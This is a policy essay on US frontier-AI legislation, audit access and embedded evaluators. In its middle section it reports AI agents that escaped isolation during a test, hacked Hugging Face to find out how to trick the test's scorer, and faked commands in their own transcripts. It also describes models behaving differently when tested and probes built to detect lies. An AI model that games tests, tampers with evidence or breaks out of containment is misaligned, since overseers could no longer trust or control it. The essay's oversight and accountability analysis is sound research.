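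The bill does much less when a danger is serious but not yet imminent. If a verifier reported that a company's safeguards against attacks on hospitals were inadequate and recommended a new filter, the company would have to reply, but the bill does not directly require it to add the filter. The Commerce Department could write rules on when companies must take corrective action.

Even a leading supporter of the bill considers this a weakness. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted the idea of independent verifiers, praised the bill the day it was introduced but asked Congress to let the government act earlier, before a catastrophe was imminent. The request is reasonable because problems are usually easier to fix when caught early, but earlier intervention would also give officials more chances to misjudge a safe model.

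Outside emergencies, attorneys general would handle enforcement. The federal attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation and a court order requiring a company to comply. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could do the same, but their case would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation. A group might therefore get a sympathetic state official to sue, but a less sympathetic federal official could then take over the dispute.

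Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models. The bill's original text already treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes injury or death.

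A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model and had escaped from a test (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

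### What a developer and a resident could each demand

The FRONTIER Act would give extensive procedural rights to a developer facing an emergency order. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice, hear its side and let it fix the problem before issuing even a provisional order. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing.

The company could then ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. It would see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only after a new review of the facts. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which would have to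 hear the case as fast as possible. The company could then appeal the court's decision.

These rights have limits. A judge could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company might have to keep a model offline for weeks while it could appeal only to the Secretary's own department. Suing would not pause a final order, and the judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. But the company would still have the right to a hearing, to see the evidence and to take its case to an independent judge, three rights that outsiders lack.

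| Step | Developer under an emergency order | Member of the public who fears a release |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | The developer's report, possibly on release day |
| Hearing | A decision within 30 days of asking | None |
| Evidence | Everything the Secretary relied on | Redacted reports |
| Burden of proof | On the government | No proceeding in which to prove anything |
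| Reasons | Written findings for a final order | None required |
| Court | Review of a final order, then an appeal | No right under the bill to sue the developer |

A member of the public could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but only "may review" one from the public. Reports could only cover incidents that had already happened. California has the same two limits.

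The campaign group could read a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's findings, which a very large developer would have to publish within 30 days. If the group suspected that the company had blacked out too much, it could not ask for a review of the redactions, because only the Under Secretary, the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could do that. A records request would not help either, because the FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act.

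The bill would give outsiders only one new lawsuit, against the verifier, and hardly anyone could win it. A seriously injured person, or the family of someone killed or seriously injured, would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier had committed wilful misconduct and caused the harm. The verifier would be immune from every other claim over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. It would also not be liable if it had followed the rules, and the people suing could not demand its documents until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case.

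Some of this imbalance is easy to justify. An emergency order would stop a company from using something it had spent billions of dollars building, and governments generally owe a hearing to people whose property they restrict. A stranger who wants the government to restrict someone else has a weaker claim to a hearing. The EU's AI Act strikes a similar balance between developers and complainants.

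The imbalance could still affect what officials do, because a Secretary who restricted a model would have to produce evidence, hold a hearing and perhaps defend the order in court, while one who ignored a warning would not. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs approved only for medical uses. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. A group that wanted an emergency order would probably face the same barrier, even if the verifier agreed with the group.

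Outsiders would do better when the Commerce Department wrote the general rules. The bill requires it to follow the usual procedure for regulations, so anyone could comment on what frameworks must contain and who may become a verifier. Under existing law, anyone could also petition for a new rule. The hospital group could ask for a rule requiring every framework to cover attacks on medical computers. If the department refused, it would have to give at least brief reasons, which a court might review. But developers could comment too, and Susan and Jason Yackee found that American agencies responded mainly to comments from businesses.

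As an outsider, the group would have no right to start the formal reporting process. Its most promising informal route would be to send its test results to the verifier. The verifier would not have to read them, but if the results convinced it that an earlier finding was no longer valid, it would have to report to the government within seven days.

### Why supporters prefer licensed verifiers

California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. His Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it targeted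 only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Fathom makes the fullest case for the design. It argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any statute, so Congress should set one standard and let competing verifiers work out how to test for it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. That risk would give verifiers a reason to keep improving their methods, which officials following a fixed checklist would lack.

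This is a good argument for flexible testing but a less convincing one on accountability. Fathom describes verifiers as answerable for real-world outcomes, yet the bill protects them from almost every lawsuit over those outcomes. Accountability would therefore depend almost entirely on the threat of losing a licence. Developers would also choose among licensed verifiers, so a verifier might win more clients by being lenient. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly government reports on the market, and a catastrophe would badly damage a lenient verifier's business. But catastrophes are rare, and a verifier could earn fees for years before one exposed its mistakes.

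There are also good reasons to deny the public full access. Details of how a model helps with a biological weapon, or how to get around its safeguards, would be dangerous to publish, and a verifier with full access can judge them privately. But these reasons don't explain why an outsider could not ask an official to check a redaction, since the check would reveal nothing unless the official agreed with her.

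The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest set of federal rules proposed so far, but expected that neither safety advocates nor big companies would be entirely happy with it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who often warns about AI, told the newspaper that the bill was a positive step.

Technical difficulties could undermine any version of the scheme. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and disagree about which risks matter most. A licensed verifier could therefore be confident and wrong, and under the bill few people outside the company and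 the government would be able to notice.

The text of the FRONTIER Act does not protect employees who report dangers, though they might have been another source of scrutiny. The act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft did protect such employees, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained, but the sponsors later split it into separate bills.

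### Could a state give outsiders more?

Most of the opposition to the bill concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) described this as matching preemption to the areas the bill would govern. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

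The clause could matter more to outsiders than anything else in the bill. Illinois's yearly audits clearly fall within it, so SB 315 might lose its main requirement, although courts would first have to decide what counts as a "new" obligation. The clause would also hinder a state that wanted to go further and let the hospital group contest a release, because the state could not require developers to get an outside body's approval before a release or to hand over test results for an outside assessment of catastrophic risk. An injured person could probably still sue a developer under ordinary product liability or nuisance law.

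The June draft would have preempted a wider range of state laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argued that three years was a lifetime in AI (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

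Technology companies want a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that inconsistent state laws were especially expensive for small businesses. His concern is fair for AI laws in general but has little to do with a bill whose audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. His association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

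On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that moves towards the critics' position. It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, and would override only weaker ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that opposes broad preemption, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that someone would still have to decide which laws are "more protective". A state law that gave residents a hearing but required fewer audits would be hard to classify.

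The revised text had not appeared by late November. Two House committees received the original bill the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

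Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

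Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. He has said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. Another House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### SpaceXAI's case against compulsory disclosure

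A court could weaken all of these laws by ruling that they unconstitutionally force companies to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. SpaceXAI, previously called xAI, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the summaries would give away trade secrets and that compelling it to publish them violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

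In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the burden is reasonable. California can argue that a dataset's sources are facts of this kind. SpaceXAI would prefer the stricter test that judges apply when a government compels people to express opinions.

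The Ninth Circuit has recently been sympathetic to companies required to write or publish judgements. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the reports would go to the state and not to the public. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation.

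A developer could cite these rulings to challenge a duty to assess and publish catastrophic risks, since estimating a risk requires judgement. The state would reply that testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent is much more factual than deciding which posts are harmful to a child. I expect that reply to succeed more often for test results than for a company's broader opinion of its own safety.

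The FRONTIER Act would make a developer publish someone else's criticism on its own website, which adds to the risk of a successful legal challenge. Congress could reduce that risk by having the Commerce Department publish the verifier's report instead. It could also rely more on inspections, which require a company to open its records but not to say anything about them.

If SpaceXAI wins on broad grounds, legislators may find confidential audits easier to defend in court than public reports. Verifiers and officials would keep most of their access, but outsiders could lose the right to information, which is the most basic right and the only one SB 53 clearly gives them. A narrow ruling about trade secrets in training data would do much less damage to safety reports. AB 2013 would probably survive the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because Section 9 of the act covers training disclosures only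 when they relate to catastrophic risk.

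## What may auditors see, and who decides what they publish?

No American statute yet requires frontier developers to admit outside auditors. Most outsiders who inspect these companies today do so by invitation, so the company decides what they see, how long they stay and how much they may publish.

### From the outputs inwards

An auditor with access only to a model's outputs sends it requests and reads the replies, as any customer can. The campaign group's expert could ask for help breaking into a hospital's patient records in a few thousand different ways and count the useful answers. She could show that a danger exists, but she could not rule one out, because an attacker might find a wording she had missed. The model might also behave differently during a test. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models tended to answer slightly more cautiously when the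 user appeared to work for an AI company, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A model's internal states provide evidence of how it reached its answer. These states are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from text, through dozens of layers, before it produces a word. An auditor who can read them can train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise patterns in the numbers, such as those that accompany a lie.

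Auditors can learn about the company as well as the model from documents and staff. Test records might show that the developer planned a hospital test and then dropped it. An engineer could explain why, and mention a record the auditor didn't know to ask for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

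Logs record what a model did during training, testing or use. They are often the best evidence of a past incident, unless the model has altered them.

### What an auditor can do without

Developers are reluctant to give auditors access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what an auditor loses without that access. It simulates three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries she can make and the size of the probe she can train, which stands in for computing power.

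One audit measured whether models treated two groups differently. The researchers trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions and used a probe to estimate the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's average predictions for the two groups. Access to the models' internals reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. The gap is a property of the outputs, so it can be calculated from enough of them.

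Another audit tested whether the developer had tampered with the evidence. The auditor sent a query, and the developer returned either the model's response to that query or its response to a different input. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect probe would score 1.

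With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08 on average, and access to all three of the model's internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11, to about 0.69. That is clearly better than guessing, but the probe would still miss many fakes or accuse many honest developers.

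The last audit looked for lies in replies from four openly available language models that had been told either to be truthful or to deceive. On the same scale, a probe trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any internal layers averaged 0.90. A probe with one internal layer and 100 conversations averaged 0.92, and one with that layer and all 3,000 conversations averaged 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing. More conversations therefore made up for much of the missing access, but on average not all of it.

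These lie detectors worked much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. Even with full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the probe had fit its training examples too closely.

Goyal and colleagues concluded that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on what the auditor wants to find. Counting how often a model helps hospital attackers is probably closest to the fairness audit, so the campaign group might need only the model's outputs if it could run enough queries. Checking that the developer had supplied the model it planned to release would be more like the tampering audit, in which extra queries didn't help without deeper access.

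The exact numbers may not apply to frontier models. Two of the audits used very small models, and the researchers trained the probes knowing which responses were honest. A real auditor often wouldn't know this. Better methods might also reveal more with the same access. But tampering should be hard to detect in general, because an auditor who sees only a plausible answer has nothing to check it against.

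### How much does the auditor have to take on trust?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At Level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At Level 2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the leading developers, and consider Levels 3 and 4 unachievable for now.

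Most assessments today rely on public information and on products anyone can use. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers of such an assessment usually can't tell exactly how a developer ran its tests, whether the results would hold in other conditions, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Developers that let auditors see their private records usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

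The paper also recommends that auditors' conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, since a new safeguard or software update could make a finding misleading within days. To protect auditors' independence, it calls for disclosure of their financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

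Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would probably get more work if developers followed its advice. The paper's description of current practice is still easy to check, because the terms of the most prominent outside investigation of 2026 are public.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free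 model use for their analysis.

They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven agreed questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI should release its next model would also want answers to the omitted questions.

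OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded its agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had begun in May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

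This access produced findings that outsiders could not have made from public information. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had also faked a command or result in the record of what it was doing. Here the models themselves tampered with the evidence, whereas in Goyal and colleagues' experiment the developer did. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, and the transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, in which some of them discussed the technique. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler fakes.

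The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warned that Sol had made mistakes, often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically and could have deliberately misled the investigators, although they didn't catch it doing so. They also thought they couldn't have done the work in the time available without it.

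OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, but it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work. The investigators reported that they had marked every redaction important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a Reuters article in The Indian Express, they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI benefited from that worry without having to threaten them. California's attorney general, who later used a subpoena to investigate the company, did not depend on it for future invitations.

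### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works on a developer's premises and in its systems, usually for longer than six days. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching pledge. Amodei reserved the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

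Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubted that this line would hold. She told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thought evaluators who were given a desk and invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, does not meet that condition, because the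 two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation, which Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead. Faculty may still do honest work, but a damaging report could cost Accenture far more than this one contract.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as of October 5, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals and had discussed having staff watch the evaluators work.

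Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions. But The Indian Express reported that Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing anything confidential without the company's consent. Under such a contract, whoever decides what is confidential has a lot of control over what the evaluator can publish.

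On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

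Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier while it reviews a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access. A company has good reasons to start cautiously with an evaluator it doesn't know, but an evaluator hoping for more access also has a reason to please the company.

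Even when an evaluator is free to state its conclusions, a company can redact much of the evidence. In a separate study of Anthropic, METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

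Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster and worsen the risks METR was concerned about. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but it does not rule out letting a second independent expert check it in confidence.

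METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration of AI development. An evaluator in the bottom tier would have needed Anthropic's approval to publish either criticism.

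OpenAI's agreements came a month after Anthropic's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its evaluators. The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

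Apollo's access to OpenAI is considerably limited. It covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The publication rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless or mistaken remark, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to publish a warning from an employee who disagrees with management.

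Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He seems to be right about Apollo's published terms, since OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can question, while employees can normally choose which colleagues to ask. He also thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, because its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

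### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also test a released model without asking the developer. They usually need only an account, but the developer can close it. Around the start of 2024, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film stills. Terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around a model's safeguards, which anyone checking those safeguards has to try. If the campaign group's expert sent a model thousands of requests for help attacking hospitals, the developer might easily mistake her for an attacker.

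Shayne Longpre, Southen and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and disclosed problems responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect those researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them in advance and offering a fair appeal against suspensions. Researchers need both because a developer that promised not to sue could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

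*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws that researchers find, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to share reports among everyone affected. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's, so reporting a flaw privately to one company may leave the others exposed.

Europe has adopted much of this as a voluntary commitment. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided they follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Each developer sets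 the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the promise doesn't cover everyone with an account.

American researchers have less protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people with hacking for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against letting researchers bypass digital locks to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. Part of its reasoning was that the researchers' problems came from other sources, such as companies' terms of service.

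The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Closing accounts is one of the few ways a developer can stop misuse of a released model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore limit safe harbours to auditors who follow established best practices. Advance registration would make impostors easier to exclude, but whoever ran the register could also exclude critics. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer run it.

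Even with a perfect safe harbour, the campaign group's expert would see only the model's outputs, and only after its release. She could show that the developer had made a mistake, but too late to prevent it.

### When the developer can end the access

A contract or public promise can give an evaluator more access than any statute has so far given outsiders, but it depends on the developer's continued consent. The campaign group is not a party to these contracts, so it generally could not enforce them.

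| Who is looking | Source of access | Can the developer end it? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with an ordinary account | Terms of service | Usually, by closing the account | The researcher, but with few rights to enforce |
| Embedded evaluator | Contract | At the latest, by not renewing it | The evaluator, while the contract lasts |
| Verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Statute | No, but the developer can choose among licensed verifiers | Federal and some state attorneys general |
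| Researcher using the EU's right to platform data | Statute | Not if the researcher qualifies | The researcher in court, and the Commission |

Voluntary access can be better than statutory access. A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily may explain its records and help them find what they need, while a company compelled by law may have its lawyers dispute every request. The German researchers who sued X won access to data that X already showed the public, while METR has seen far more sensitive material at Anthropic without a lawsuit.

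When access depends on a developer's permission, the developer has most reason to withdraw it when an evaluator is close to finding something that could delay a valuable release. OpenAI had planned for the Hugging Face investigators to stay two days, and it invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. A company with more to hide could have ended their access after the second day.

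## How could outsiders be given a right to contest a release?

A legislature could give outsiders a right that a developer couldn't withdraw, unlike an invitation to inspect its models. It could let outsiders sue, pay them to sue on the state's behalf, or let them petition a regulator. It could also set up an independent appeals panel or fund an official to object for the public. The American bills that allow private lawsuits mostly offer them to people AI has already harmed.

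### What the bills say about private lawsuits

*Model Legislation* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a federal agency to license advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the bill, *RTFB*, developers would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model's weights and the deployment. Three randomly chosen human reviewers, called "AI judges", would review each application within 60 days. A company that lost could go to an appeals board and then to court. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because it gave companies several attempts at approval when the worse mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.

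The bill also included a private right of action over harm. Developers would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay however careful they had been, with an exception for some honest errors. The government would check a model before its release, but outsiders could bring their own lawsuits only afterwards.

A 2026 bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a similar gap. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until they had complied with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, according to her office's summary. Private parties could sue over harm from a defective design or a failure to warn, but the summary mentions no right to sue over breaches of the deployment ban. The bill's table of contents refers to "harm to business or consumer", so a hospital might be able to sue after an attack (Office of Senator Blackburn).

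Two other federal bills would also let people sue after harm occurs. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the AI LEAD Act would give people four years to sue after they discovered a harm and its cause, and would let states keep stronger protections. The AI Civil Rights Act would let people sue if an algorithm violated their rights, for example by discriminating against them. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the AI Civil Rights Act as only introduced.

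Some state proposals would help people who have never used the model. The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to non-users, who could include patients in a hospital that someone else attacked. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two template bills for states. The first, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat frontier AI like blasting with explosives, where whoever does it pays for the damage. The second, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat models as products and allow joint liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies.

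The threat of paying compensation can still affect a company's decision to release a model, but it weakens as the harm grows. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion has no extra financial reason to avoid causing $500 billion of damage. This weakness is the main argument for rights that apply before anyone is hurt.

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues want private lawsuits as part of a broader set of rules. They argue that audits and transparency only appear to provide accountability unless lawmakers also set substantive limits on what companies may build. Their criticism applies equally to a right to contest a release, because a judge needs a rule for deciding an objection.

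### Suing before anyone is hurt

A citizen suit could let outsiders enforce a developer's duties before a release. Under the Clean Air Act, private groups must usually give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. A legislature could copy this for AI. The campaign group that fears hospital attacks would notify the attorney general and the developer that the developer had skipped a test it promised in its safety framework. If neither acted, the group could ask a judge to delay the release until the developer ran the test.

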